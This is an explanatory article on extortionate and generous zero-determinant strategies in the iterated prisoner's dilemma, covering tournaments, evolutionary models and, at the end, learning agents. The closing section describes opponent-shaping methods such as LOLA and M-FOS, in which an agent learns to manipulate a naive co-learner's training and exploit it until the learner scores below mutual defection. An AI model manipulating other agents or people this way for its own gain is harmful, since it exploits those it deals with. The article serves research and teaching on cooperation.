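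Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, define extortioners and generous players by who can score more. An extortioner either scores more than its co-player or both get P, while a generous player either scores less or both get R. The limits on the combined score, at least 2 and at most 6 points a round, explain these outcomes. If ZD-GTFT-2 averaged more than 3, its line would put the co-player above 3 as well, and their combined score would exceed 6. So both average at most 3, and ZD-GTFT-2 falls at least as far below 3 as the co-player. Similarly, Extort-2's line cannot run below 1, because both players would then average less than 1 and their combined score would be under 2.

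*Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* (Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen, 2013) places all three strategies in one family using two numbers, a baseline and a slope. The baseline is the score at which the two players are level, which is also what the strategy earns against a copy of itself. The slope is the number of points the co-player gains for each point the player gains, or 1/χ. Extort-2 has baseline 1 and slope 1/2, and ZD-GTFT-2 has baseline 3 and the same slope. Tit-for-tat has slope 1 and always scores the same as its co-player, so it has no single baseline and its score against itself depends on the opening moves.

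Axelrod-Python's *Source code for axelrod.strategies.zero_determinant* builds the whole family from one recipe. With slope s, baseline l and a positive constant φ, the first and last probabilities are

p1 = 1 − φ(1 − s)(R − l)

p4 = φ(1 − s)(l − P)

A strategy with baseline P has p1 below 1 and p4 = 0, and is extortionate. A strategy with baseline R has p1 = 1 and p4 above 0, and is generous. At slope 1 the baseline has no effect, so p1 = 1 and p4 = 0, as in tit-for-tat. Within this family, the responses to mutual cooperation (p1) and mutual defection (p4) therefore distinguish the types, while p2 and p3 can be misleading. Notation differs between papers. Stewart and Plotkin use χ for the slope, which is the inverse of the extortion factor.

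Full cooperation is a best reply to all three strategies, but the size of the incentive to cooperate differs. Moving from constant defection to full cooperation raises a co-player's score by 2 points a round against tit-for-tat (from 1 to 3), by 1.25 against Extort-2 (from 1 to 2.25) and by 1.11 against ZD-GTFT-2 (from 1.89 to 3). A full cooperator scores as much against ZD-GTFT-2 as against tit-for-tat, but a constant defector gives up the least against ZD-GTFT-2. Tit-for-tat might therefore be better for teaching a stubborn defector to cooperate.

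### Scores in each pairing

When both players enforce a line, their scores lie where the two lines cross. Let x be Extort-2's score and y ZD-GTFT-2's. Extort-2 imposes x = 2y − 1 and ZD-GTFT-2 imposes y = 2x − 3, so x = 7/3 and y = 5/3. The other entries below come from the crossing points or the long-run frequencies. Each cell gives the row strategy's score first.

| | Always cooperates | Flips a coin | Always defects | Extort-2 | Tit-for-tat | ZD-GTFT-2 |
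|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Extort-2** | 3.50, 2.25 | 2.47, 1.74 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 | 2.33, 1.67 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 3.00, 3.00 | 2.25, 2.25 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.00, 3.00 | 3.00, 3.00 |
| **ZD-GTFT-2** | 3.00, 3.00 | 2.12, 2.56 | 0.78, 1.89 | 1.67, 2.33 | 3.00, 3.00 | 3.00, 3.00 |

The entry for tit-for-tat against itself assumes that both players open with cooperation.

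Extort-2 never finishes behind its opponent, and ZD-GTFT-2 never finishes ahead. But Extort-2's advantage is worth something only when its opponent cooperates. Against tit-for-tat, a match that opens with mutual cooperation reaches mutual defection after about 13 rounds on average. When Extort-2 defects on a cooperating tit-for-tat player, tit-for-tat retaliates in the next round, and two times in three Extort-2 defects again in that round. Both then keep defecting, because neither strategy cooperates after mutual defection. Two copies of Extort-2 reach mutual defection even sooner, after about 10 rounds.

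ZD-GTFT-2 avoids this deadlock because its offers keep restarting cooperation, although it and Extort-2 still defect together in about 44% of rounds. It earns 1.67 where tit-for-tat earns 1, but it also gives Extort-2 2.33. A player who cares only about its own total should therefore prefer ZD-GTFT-2, while tit-for-tat is the better choice for making extortion unprofitable.

ZD-GTFT-2 resembles an older strategy, generous tit-for-tat, which cooperates after every cooperative move and forgives a fixed share of defections whatever its own last move was. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Molander worked out in 1985 how much forgiveness such a strategy can afford:

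Forgiveness rate = the smaller of 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P)

Under the standard payoffs, the two limits on the forgiveness rate are 1/3 and 1/2. The lower one applies, so the strategy is (1, 1/3, 1, 1/3). The encyclopedia's text gives a rate of 25%, which does not match the formula. Each limit rules out one way of exploiting the strategy. A player who defects once gains 2 points and then loses 3 if the strategy retaliates, so the defection breaks even if the probability of retaliation is 2/3. A constant defector averages 1 plus 4 times the forgiveness rate, which reaches 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation, only when the rate is 1/2.

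Under these payoffs, generous tit-for-tat does not enforce a linear relation between the two players' scores. Against a constant defector it averages 0.67 to the defector's 2.33, so it falls short of R by three and a half times as much as the defector does. Against a coin-flipper it averages 2 to 2.83, and its shortfall is six times as large. Stewart and Plotkin count it among the ZD strategies because they use the payoffs of the donation game, in which a cooperator pays a fixed cost to give the other player a larger benefit. In that game, generous tit-for-tat holds the co-player's score at R.

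### What mistakes do

So far both players have always made the moves they intended. Now suppose a player occasionally makes the opposite move by accident, and both players see it and respond as usual.

Two tit-for-tat players cannot correct a slip. After one defects by accident, they take turns retaliating until one of them slips again. That second slip is as likely to lead to mutual defection as to restore cooperation, and a slip during mutual defection starts the alternation again. Over a long game, the pair spends half its time alternating (for an average of 2.5 each), a quarter in mutual cooperation and a quarter in mutual defection, so each player's overall average approaches 2.25. Making slips rarer lengthens each phase but does not change the overall average.

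Two ZD-GTFT-2 players begin to alternate in the same way, but the one who has just suffered a defection forgives it one time in eight. The other has already gone back to cooperating, so forgiving once ends the alternation. On average, the alternation lasts eight rounds, counting the slip, and the pair loses 8 points in total. Between two generous tit-for-tat players, who forgive one time in three, it lasts three rounds on average.

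An accidental defection does little harm when Extort-2 plays a co-player who always cooperates, because the co-player's next cooperative moves draw Extort-2 back into cooperation. But if the co-player, like Extort-2, won't cooperate first after mutual defection, both keep defecting until one of them cooperates by accident. Even that usually fails to restore cooperation. When a tit-for-tat player cooperates by accident, Extort-2 cooperates in the next round only one time in three, and by then tit-for-tat is already copying Extort-2's earlier defection.

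The next table gives long-run scores when each player's move comes out wrong one time in 100.

| Pair | Without mistakes | With 1% mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat, tit-for-tat** | 3.00, 3.00 | 2.25, 2.25 |
| **ZD-GTFT-2, ZD-GTFT-2** | 3.00, 3.00 | 2.93, 2.93 |
| **ZD-GTFT-2, tit-for-tat** | 3.00, 3.00 | 2.86, 2.90 |
| **Extort-2, ZD-GTFT-2** | 2.33, 1.67 | 2.35, 1.70 |
| **Extort-2, tit-for-tat** | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.23, 1.19 |
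| **Extort-2, Extort-2** | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.16, 1.16 |

Mistakes slightly help pairs that would otherwise stay deadlocked, but Extort-2 and tit-for-tat still defect together in about 88% of rounds. Tit-for-tat loses the most from mistakes, though one generous partner is enough to recover most of the loss.

Forgiveness helps a player only while mistakes are fairly uncommon. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a tournament in which each move had a 10% chance of being altered. Tit-for-tat came sixth of 21, behind the more forgiving tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row. But as the error rate approaches one half, even a reciprocator's moves become random, and the best reply to random moves is to always defect.

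Misreading the other side's move also disturbs the score lines. *Unbeatable imitation of a friend* (2025) notes that tit-for-tat generally stops enforcing equal scores when players sometimes misread moves. If tit-for-tat misreads one move in 100, it sometimes punishes a full cooperator and finishes ahead, 3.02 to 2.97. With the same error rate against a constant defector, it sometimes rewards cooperation that never happened and finishes behind, 0.99 to 1.04.

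Extortion loses its guarantee for the same reason. *Extortion under Uncertainty* (Hao, Rong and Zhou, 2014) studies a game in which each player receives only an unreliable signal of the other's move. A player can still impose a straight-line relation between the two scores, but can no longer be sure of finishing at least level. Suppose Extort-2 plays a constant defector. When Extort-2 defects and misreads the other's defection as cooperation, it cooperates in the next round with probability one third, and the defector then collects 5 points if it does. With one misreading in 100, Extort-2 averages about 0.99 points per round and the defector about 1.03. The paper also shows that a weaker form of extortion survives, in which any rise in the extortioner's score exceeds the rise in the co-player's by a fixed percentage. The conditions for it tighten as noise increases.

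### Why a single match can mislead

Even without noise, one match reveals only the responses that the co-player happens to provoke. A full cooperator never defects, so a match against it shows only how a player acts after CC and DC. In such a match, Extort-2 looks like a cooperative player with occasional lapses. A tit-for-tat strategy that does have lapses can produce the same result. For example, (2/3, 0, 1, 0) defects one time in three after mutual cooperation and always cooperates again in the next round. It exploits a full cooperator in a quarter of all rounds, as Extort-2 does, and the scores are again 3.5 and 2.25.

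Extort-2 lapses into defection less often than a reciprocator does, but its lapses last three rounds on average instead of one. A short match may contain too few lapses to show this difference. If Extort-2 opens with cooperation against a full cooperator, there is about an 11% chance that it will not defect in 20 rounds, which would make its play identical to tit-for-tat's. One in three of its lapses also lasts a single round, like a reciprocator's.

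Changing the co-player does not always make extortion easier to distinguish from tit-for-tat. Against a constant defector, Extort-2 and tit-for-tat both settle into permanent defection. A long match against a tit-for-tat co-player shows the difference more clearly. The reciprocator with lapses falls into alternating retaliation and averages 2.5 points per round, whereas Extort-2 ends in mutual defection and averages 1. In the early rounds, however, either match could look to an observer like two reciprocators retaliating against each other.

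An extortioner can look like a reciprocator by chance, even in a match that includes every combination of moves. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* includes a 20-round match between Extort-2 and a player who alternates between cooperation and defection. Extort-2 cooperated after both rounds of mutual cooperation and never cooperated after mutual defection. When it cooperated and the other player defected, it defected in the next round four times out of five. When it defected and the other player cooperated, it returned to cooperation three times out of eight. From these frequencies alone, Extort-2 looks like a reciprocator that is slow to resume cooperation but shows no tendency to break off mutual cooperation.

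The players scored 51 and 36 in that match, 31 and 16 points more than mutual defection would have given them. Those gains are close to the two-to-one ratio, but 20 rounds do not guarantee it. Ueda (2026), in *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting*, proves that the expected total departure from any ZD strategy's line stays within a fixed bound, however long the match. The bound is 5 points for tit-for-tat, 8 for ZD-GTFT-2 and 18 for Extort-2 (from φ = 1/18). Over 20 rounds, 18 points is 0.9 a round, and luck can add to that in an individual match.

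## When extortion pays and when it loses

Over a long match, an extortioner never finishes behind its co-player. Extortioners win a great many matches but collect few points. They therefore do well when wins are counted, but most tournaments rank entrants by total points, and in models of evolution points determine which strategies spread.

Suppose the six strategies in the previous section's table of pairwise scores play a round-robin in which each also meets a copy of itself. Extort-2 wins three matches and ties three, yet its average of 1.88 points a round is the lowest of the six. ZD-GTFT-2 wins no match but has the highest average, 2.26. The other four average between 2.13 and 2.22, close enough that a slightly different set of opponents would reorder them. Extort-2 comes last because it earns only 1 point a round against the constant defector, tit-for-tat and its own copy, which make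 up half its opponents.

### Tournament rankings

Stewart and Plotkin's 2012 tournament had 19 strategies, most of them classics such as tit-for-tat, win-stay-lose-shift and unconditional defection. ZD-GTFT-2 outscored all the others, as Hilbe and colleagues report in *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, while Extort-2 stood out for its number of wins. According to Axelrod-Python's documentation, the published account leaves the details of the tournament unclear, so the library's developers had to guess how some entrants worked. The results also come from a small, hand-picked set of strategies.

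*Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* reruns that tournament and then reports a much larger one, with 204 strategies from the same library:

| Rank | Strategy | Score per round | Matches won | Rounds of mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 (trained) | 2.94 | 23% | 9% |
| 31 | ZD-GTFT-2 | 2.72 | 0% | 8% |
| 69 | Tit-for-tat | 2.64 | 0% | 16% |
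| 88 | Win-stay-lose-shift | 2.62 | 10% | 12% |
| 200 | Extort-2 | 1.82 | 85% | 65% |
| 203 | Always defect | 1.81 | 93% | 80% |

Two greedier extortioners, with χ = 4 and χ = 3, came 201st and 202nd. Extort-2 gains twice as much above 1 as its co-player does, so its co-players must have averaged about 1.41 points a round. Extort-2 therefore earned about 0.41 points a round more than its co-players did on average, but 0.82 less than tit-for-tat earned against the same field.

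Extort-2's total was low because 65% of its rounds were mutual defection. In the other 35%, it averaged about 3.36 points a round, more than the 3.14 that the top scorer averaged outside mutual defection. Extortion scored well when co-players went along with it, but few did. Press and Dyson's argument depends on a co-player who adjusts its play to earn more from the extortioner, whereas a tit-for-tat player keeps retaliating.

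Extort-2 outscores tit-for-tat only in a field that is very easy to exploit. If the field contains only unconditional cooperators and tit-for-tat players, more than 80% must be unconditional cooperators. But a constant defector does even better in any such mixture, so extortion has an edge over plain defection only when co-players respond to how they are treated.

The top scorer placed first because of its training. In *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) optimised strategies to play against more than 170 others from the library, which gives those strategies an advantage in a tournament drawn from it. The high scorers in the 204-strategy tournament did not extort one another, but they extorted many low-ranking strategies. The paper concludes that "unconditional extortion is self defeating".

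A ranking from a single field of strategies might reflect that field's peculiarities, so Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) varied the field in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*. They drew about 11,400 random groups of 3 to 195 strategies and ran four tournaments with each group, about 45,600 in total: one of fixed length, one with noise, one with a random ending, and one with both noise and a random ending. No strategy did well in all four types, and no strategy designed as a ZD strategy, extortionate or generous, reached the top 15 in any of them. Trained strategies took ten of the top 15 places in the fixed-length tournaments without noise. Glynatsi and colleagues suggest that ZD strategies do poorly because they try to exploit everyone and their one-round memory does not let them return to mutual cooperation with stronger co-players. That explanation fits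 Extort-2 better than ZD-GTFT-2, which does not exploit anyone.

Glynatsi and colleagues nevertheless found some reward for exploitation. They recommend being "a little bit envious", whereas Axelrod advised players not to envy a co-player's score. In their example tournament, the winner defected while its co-player cooperated in 19% of rounds, and the reverse happened in 7%. Strategies that played more like an extortionate rule also tended to rank higher, with a correlation of 0.47 in standard tournaments. This correlation is weak evidence for extortion, because the measure treats tit-for-tat, the case χ = 1, as a perfect fit.

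### Why extortioners undercut themselves

The mix of strategies in a tournament is fixed, but in a model of evolution players copy whoever scores well, so a successful strategy changes the mix of opponents it faces. The next table shows the scores when Extort-2 enters a large population of players using another strategy, first while Extort-2 is rare and then once nearly everyone has adopted it. The scores are long-run averages, assuming players make no mistakes.

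| Other strategy | Extort-2, while rare | Other strategy, while Extort-2 is rare | Extort-2, once common | Other strategy, once Extort-2 is common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3.50 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 2.25 |
| Always defect | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 2.25 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 1.63 |
| ZD-GTFT-2 | 2.33 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 1.67 |

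Extort-2 gains ground only against unconditional cooperators. As it spreads, its players meet one another more often and earn only 1 point a round when they do, while a cooperator still earns 2.25 against an extortioner. The two strategies score equally when Extort-2 makes up two sevenths of the population, and it spreads no further. Against ZD-GTFT-2, Extort-2 finishes each match 0.67 points a round ahead, but in a large population of the two strategies its average score is 0.67 lower than ZD-GTFT-2's, whatever their proportions.

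Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, analyze the problem in terms of evolutionary stability. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if it earns more against itself than any newcomer earns against it. If the two amounts are equal, the strategy must earn more against the newcomer than the newcomer earns against itself. Any extortioner earns 1 against itself, but a strategy that always cooperates earns more than 1 against the extortioner, so no extortionate strategy is stable in a large population.

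Their simulations, by contrast, mostly concern a ZD strategy that is not extortionate. This strategy, (0.99, 0.97, 0.02, 0.01), fixes its co-player's average payoff at 2. It averages 2.45 against win-stay-lose-shift, so it wins every long match between them, but two win-stay-lose-shift players average 3 each when they play each other. In populations of 1,024 players, each matched with eight others at random, win-stay-lose-shift drove the ZD strategy to extinction even when the ZD strategy started with 60% of the population.

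Adami and Hintze then let the four probabilities mutate. Populations that started with the same ZD strategy evolved into forgiving cooperators that were not ZD, although the ZD strategy would have outcompeted those cooperators without mutation. A ZD strategy depends on an exact relation between its probabilities, and most mutations break that relation. Its descendants then compete without the control over scores that had protected it.

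Lee, Harper and Fryer (2015) tested extortion more directly in *The Art of War*. They placed one newcomer among 99 residents, reversed 5% of moves at random and ran at least 10,000 simulations for each pairing. A newcomer whose strategy made no difference to its success would take over in 1% of runs. A single unconditional cooperator took over a population of extortioners in about 55% of runs, a generous ZD player in 28%, a win-stay-lose-shift player in 21% and a tit-for-tat player in 10%. A single extortioner took over only from constant defectors, and in fewer than 2% of runs. It never replaced unconditional cooperators, as expected if extortioners stop spreading once they make up a modest share of the population.

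### A step towards cooperation

In these simulations, extortion succeeds only against constant defectors, but this matters because cooperative strategies struggle to displace defectors. In a large population of defectors, a single win-stay-lose-shift player averages 0.5 points, because it cooperates every other round and the defectors exploit it each time. The defectors average 1, and so does an extortioner, so extortioners can spread by chance. Once extortioners have replaced the defectors, they earn 1 from one another, while a win-stay-lose-shift player earns 1.63 against them, so selection favours it.

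In their 2013 paper on the evolution of extortion, Hilbe and colleagues tested whether extortion can help a population move from defection to cooperation. They used a donation game in which cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the co-player 3. When the only strategies were constant defection and win-stay-lose-shift, most players were defectors at every population size. Adding an extortioner with χ = 2 shifted large populations towards win-stay-lose-shift. The extortioner itself was never the most common strategy, and adding tit-for-tat instead worked slightly better. They describe extortion as a catalyst for cooperation that selection then removes.

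In *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, Hilbe and colleagues simulated populations in which every strategy enforces a straight-line relation between the players' scores, then repeated the simulations without any strategies close to extortion. Average payoffs fell at every population size, and cooperation became almost impossible to reach in large populations. Mutants in this model stay close to their parents, so the only path from constant defection to generosity passes through extortionate strategies. A wider range of strategies or larger mutations would open other paths, including one through tit-for-tat, so extortion probably helps cooperation evolve more often than it is necessary for it.

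Cooperation in this model does not last either. While everyone is cooperating, unconditional cooperators earn the same as generous players, so they can become common by chance, and selfish strategies can then exploit them. Populations cycle between cooperation and selfishness, but larger ones spend more of their time cooperating.

### How generous strategies take over

In 2013, Stewart and Plotkin studied which ZD strategies could resist replacement once a whole population of N players had adopted them. They call a strategy robust if no mutant has more than a 1/N chance of replacing it, which is the chance by luck alone. Their result assumes weak selection, meaning that a higher score only slightly raises a player's chance of being copied.

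Only generous strategies are robust, and they must not be too generous. If χ is the ratio of the generous player's shortfall below R to its co-player's, the condition is

χ ≤ (2N − 1)/(N + 1).

The limit is 1.73 for a population of 10 and 1.97 for 100, and it approaches 2 as the population grows but never reaches it. ZD-GTFT-2 has a ratio of exactly 2, so it slightly exceeds the limit at every population size.

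A lone exploiter poses little threat to a generous population. Exploiting lowers its own score below R in every match, while each resident meets it only once and earns R from everyone else. An exploiter that also cooperates with its own kind is more dangerous, because it does better as its numbers grow. The limit on χ keeps the residents' losses small enough to withstand even this kind of exploiter. Stewart and Plotkin also proved that in any population larger than two, selection favours some robust generous strategy over every ZD strategy that does not sustain full mutual cooperation with itself, a group that includes all extortioners.

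In simulations where populations could move through all memory-one strategies, they spent more than 100 times longer near the robust generous strategies than chance would predict. Extortioners did worse than chance except in very small populations. The figure of 100 needs some care, because the robust generous strategies occupy so little of the space that chance would rarely put a population there. Win-stay-lose-shift also did well, and which strategy did best depended on population size, the mutation rate and the strategies available. Hilbe and colleagues had found that selection disfavours ZD strategies as a class. Both results can hold, because the successful generous strategies are only a small part of that class.

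The advantage of generosity also depends on stable payoffs. Stewart and Plotkin later found that selfish strategies can do better in large populations when the available payoffs vary, according to Penn Arts & Sciences' *Biologists Find Evolution Favors Strategic Cooperation and Selfishness*.

### Where extortion lasts

In a very small population, a player's own matches against its rivals make up most of the comparison between them. Take a group with one Extort-2 player in which everyone else uses ZD-GTFT-2:

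| Group size | Extort-2's average | Average of each ZD-GTFT-2 player |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| 4 | 2.33 | 2.56 |
| 10 | 2.33 | 2.85 |

In a population of two, a player who outscores its co-player also outscores the rest of the population. Each additional generous player gives the other generous players one more match in which both sides earn 3. More generally, an extortioner outscores generous players with the same χ only if the group is smaller than 1 + χ, so greedier extortioners can stay ahead in somewhat larger groups. Hilbe and colleagues found the same threshold for win-stay-lose-shift in the donation game. When they allowed all memory-one strategies, extortion lost its advantage once the population exceeded about ten.

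A prize for finishing ahead can also help extortion hold up. Hilbe and colleagues reported in 2014 that, in experiments with people, extortioners beat each co-player but earned less than generous players. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* describes in its title a case where extortion holds up.

Extortion can also last in large populations if extortioners never play each other. This happens when the two players come from separate populations, such as a host species and its symbionts. Separation alone is not enough to sustain extortion, however, because successful extortioners still have an incentive to switch to constant defection.

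A difference in the speed of evolution removes this temptation for long enough that extortion pays. Hilbe and colleagues simulated 40 hosts with 20 symbionts each, all of which began as unconditional cooperators. When both species evolved at the same pace, both ended in constant defection. When the symbionts evolved 200 times faster, they defected at first and gained from it. But the hosts gradually became extortionate, and the symbionts adapted by cooperating. The hosts finished with more than the payoff for mutual cooperation and with over ten times the symbionts' gain. Biologists call the slower side's advantage the Red King effect.

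The tenfold figure is only an illustration, because it comes from single runs chosen as typical, under one set of payoffs. The mechanism is the one Press and Dyson described for two individuals. The hosts act as the fixed extortioner because they hardly change, not because they have foresight, and the other side changes quickly enough to find its best reply.

The remaining way to make extortion last is to use it only against other strategies. Adami and Hintze proposed players that carry a recognisable tag, cooperate with anyone who has the same tag and use a ZD strategy against everyone else. With the ZD strategy from their simulations, these players outcompete constant defectors if they start as more than 20% of the population. If the defectors can also recognise and cooperate with each other, the required share rises to 69%.

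A tagged version of Extort-2 does better in the same calculation. It earns 3 from its own kind and loses nothing to a constant defector in the long run, so it can spread from any starting share. Against defectors that cooperate among themselves, it needs just over half the population to spread. The tag works only while other strategies cannot copy it, and any strategy that does worse because of the tag would gain by copying it.

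Lee and colleagues built a player that can recognise its own type without a tag. For its first ten rounds against anyone new, it chooses the moves that reveal most about the other's strategy. Two players of this type choose their moves by the same method, so each can predict the other and recognise it, usually even when 5% of moves go wrong. After that, the player cooperates with its own type and picks the best rule against the rest, given how common each type has become. Against tit-for-tat, for example, it does better by cooperating while its own type is rare and defecting once its own type is common.

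One such player took over a population of 99 extortioners about 51% of the time and a population of generous ZD players 16% of the time. None of the six memory-one strategies tested ever displaced it. Press and Dyson's theorem that a longer memory gives no advantage against a memory-one player still holds, because it covers one match. In a population, memory also affects what players earn from their own kind. The trained strategies at the top of the 204-strategy ranking similarly cooperate with each other and extort weak opponents. But extortion is only one of their several responses, and most of their points come from cooperation.

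### Partners and rivals

Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak (2018), in *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity*, organise these findings around two aims a strategy can have. A partner aims for both players to earn R, and it responds to exploitation so that the exploiter earns less than R. A rival aims never to earn less than its co-player. *Study examines how 'partner and rival' strategies can foster or destroy cooperation* (2018), a news report on the paper, explains that a partner may earn less than its co-player, but that the co-player would still have earned more by cooperating fully.

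Under the standard payoffs, you can classify a strategy from only the most a co-player can earn against it and whether it can score less than the co-player over a long match.

| Strategy | Most a co-player can earn | Can it finish behind? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extort-2 | 2.25 | No | Rival |
| Always defect | 1 | No | Rival |
| ZD-GTFT-2 | 3 | Yes | Partner |
| Tit-for-tat | 3 | No | Both |
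| Win-stay-lose-shift | 3 | Yes | Almost a partner |
| Always cooperate | 5 | Yes | Neither |

Win-stay-lose-shift narrowly fails to make cooperation the better choice for an opponent, because constant defection earns as much against it as full cooperation does. Two tit-for-tat players can cooperate with each other, but their cooperation breaks down once they make mistakes.

Nowak told the Harvard Gazette (2018) that partners and rivals make up a very small subset of all strategies for repeated games, but that "evolution always leads to one or the other". According to Hilbe and colleagues, small populations and short games favour rivals, while large populations and stable relationships favour partners.

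Short games favour rivals because the game may end before an exploited partner can retaliate. Glynatsi and colleagues found a similar pattern in their tournaments. When matches could end at random after any round, several winners cooperated much less than the average entrant, and success depended more on retaliating quickly.

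## How learning agents come to extort

Hilbe and colleagues' simulated hosts became extortionate without anyone designing the strategy, because their symbionts adapted 200 times faster. The training methods that lead learning agents to extort create a similar gap in speed. The co-player updates its policy after every episode, which is one complete repeated game. The agent updates its own policy only after many episodes, and tries to raise its total score over all of them.

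Whether an agent learns to extort depends on two training conditions. First, the co-player must be learning, because an extortioner profits by changing what the co-player does. Against a co-player whose rule never changes, an agent that maximises its own score learns the best reply. Second, the agent's reward must cover many of the co-player's updates, so that the agent gains from what the co-player learns.

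| Co-player | What the agent maximises | Typical outcome in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Its own score | Best reply to the co-player's rule |
| Learning | Its score in the current episode | Mutual defection |
| Learning | Its score after the co-player's next update | Tit-for-tat, if both players look ahead |
| Learning | Its total score over many updates | Extortion, or harsher exploitation |

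### Why two naive learners end in mutual defection

Much of this research uses the payoffs R = −1, S = −3, T = 0 and P = −2. Whatever the co-player does, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the co-player's by 2, as in a donation game. This makes it easy to work out when a learner gains by cooperating.

Suppose the co-player reacts only to the learner's last move. It cooperates with probability y if the learner cooperated and with probability x if the learner defected. Call the difference, y − x, its responsiveness. If the learner cooperates in a share c of rounds, the co-player cooperates in a share x + (y − x)·c over a long game, and so

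Learner's score = −2 + 2x + [2(y − x) − 1]·c

Cooperating more raises the learner's score only if the co-player's responsiveness is above one half. Tit-for-tat has a responsiveness of 1 and a coin-flipper has 0.

Random policies rarely react strongly enough. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) draws the starting probabilities so that about two thirds of them fall between 0.27 and 0.73. Fewer than one in twenty simple reactive policies drawn this way would have a responsiveness above one half. Both learners therefore usually begin by learning to cooperate less. Responsiveness can never exceed y, so as a learner's probabilities of cooperating fall towards zero, it gives the other learner even less reason to cooperate.

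In Foerster and colleagues' experiments, pairs of naive learners ended with an average payoff of −1.98, almost the same as for mutual defection. Neither learner accounted for how its policy affected what the other would learn next.

### LOLA looks one update ahead

Foerster and colleagues designed Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA) to fill this gap. Let θ1 and θ2 be the two players' policies, and V1 and V2 their expected total rewards. A naive learner raises V1(θ1, θ2). LOLA instead raises V1(θ1, θ2 + Δθ2), where Δθ2 is the step that a naive co-player would take next:

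Δθ2 = η × (gradient of V2 with respect to θ2)

Here η is the co-player's assumed learning rate. For small steps, this leads to the update

new θ1 = old θ1 + δ·∇₁V1 + δη·(∇₂V1)ᵀ·∇₁∇₂V2

where ∇₁ and ∇₂ are gradients with respect to the two policies. The term δ·∇₁V1 is the naive learner's update. LOLA adds a term that combines two pieces of information. ∇₂V1 measures how a change in the co-player's policy would affect the agent's reward, and ∇₁∇₂V2 measures how a change in the agent's policy would redirect the co-player's next step. The added term therefore pushes the agent towards policies that teach the co-player something useful to the agent.

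In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent benefits when its co-player learns to cooperate. The score formula above gives the co-player's incentive to cooperate as twice the agent's responsiveness, minus 1. The agent can therefore strengthen this incentive by cooperating more after the co-player cooperates and less after it defects. When both players use LOLA, both become more responsive. Once both players' responsiveness exceeds one half, even the naive part of the update favours cooperation.

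The resulting play is close to tit-for-tat. Over 50 training runs, Foerster and colleagues put the probability of tit-for-tat play at 81%, and the agents' average payoff was −1.06. When the agents had to estimate gradients from sampled games, these figures fell to 66% and −1.17.

This only works if the assumed learning rate is large enough, because η multiplies the whole added term. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) found in *COLA* that at a rate of 0.03, every method they tested ended in mutual defection. They also point out that LOLA wrongly treats its co-player as a naive learner even when the co-player is another LOLA agent. They built a version in which the two agents model each other's updates consistently. At a rate of 1, it still came close to the best possible total payoff, so cooperation does not seem to depend on LOLA's mistaken assumption.

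Against an actual naive learner, LOLA finishes ahead, scoring −1.28 to the learner's −1.54. But it earns less than the −1 it would get from mutual cooperation, whereas a successful extortioner earns more. Lu and colleagues suspect that LOLA's short horizon limits its score. LOLA counts only what it gains from the co-player's next update, but a co-player that starts out defecting needs many updates to concede fully.

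### M-FOS plays an outer game of 100 updates

Lu and colleagues' own method, Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS), treats the co-player's whole course of learning as a game in itself. Each step of this outer game is one episode of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Training works as follows:

1. Both players start with random policies.
2. M-FOS's neural network observes the policies that both players used in the last episode, and outputs the policy that M-FOS will use in the next one.
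3. The co-player updates its own policy with its usual learning rule.
4. The two new policies play an episode, and M-FOS receives its score as a reward.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the co-player has made 100 updates. A training algorithm then adjusts the network to raise M-FOS's total reward over the whole outer game, and a new outer game begins.

The network stays the same during an outer game, but the policies it outputs can change between episodes. M-FOS can play tit-for-tat in one episode and defect throughout the next, if that raises its total score. It can also accept a low score in early episodes, because later episodes count towards the same total.

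M-FOS is "model-free" in that it learns by trial and error how co-players respond, without a formula for their learning rule. LOLA requires that formula and second derivatives of the co-player's reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, M-FOS still observes the co-player's exact probabilities of cooperating, which an agent that sees only moves would have to estimate.

Lu and colleagues also tested M-FOS in a harder setting, the Coin Game, in which two players collect coins on a small grid and M-FOS sees only past play. M-FOS scored 44.26 against a naive learner's −24.62. But Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* that an experienced agent can hold back a new learner in this game just by reaching all the coins first. A large win in the Coin Game is therefore weaker evidence of shaping than a win in the prisoner's dilemma.

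### More than fixed extortion

In the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS averaged −0.51 against a naive learner, which averaged −2.14. Given the game's payoffs, these scores imply that M-FOS cooperated about 40% of the time and the naive learner about 95%.

M-FOS scored 1.49 above mutual defection, while the naive learner scored 0.14 below it and would have done better by defecting in every round. No extortionate strategy could produce these scores, because it fixes the ratio between the two players' gains, so neither can gain unless the other does too.

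M-FOS achieved this by changing its rule as the learner changed. In the run that Lu and colleagues visualise, it first plays tit-for-tat until the learner has become cooperative enough, then alternates between an extortion-like policy and outright defection.

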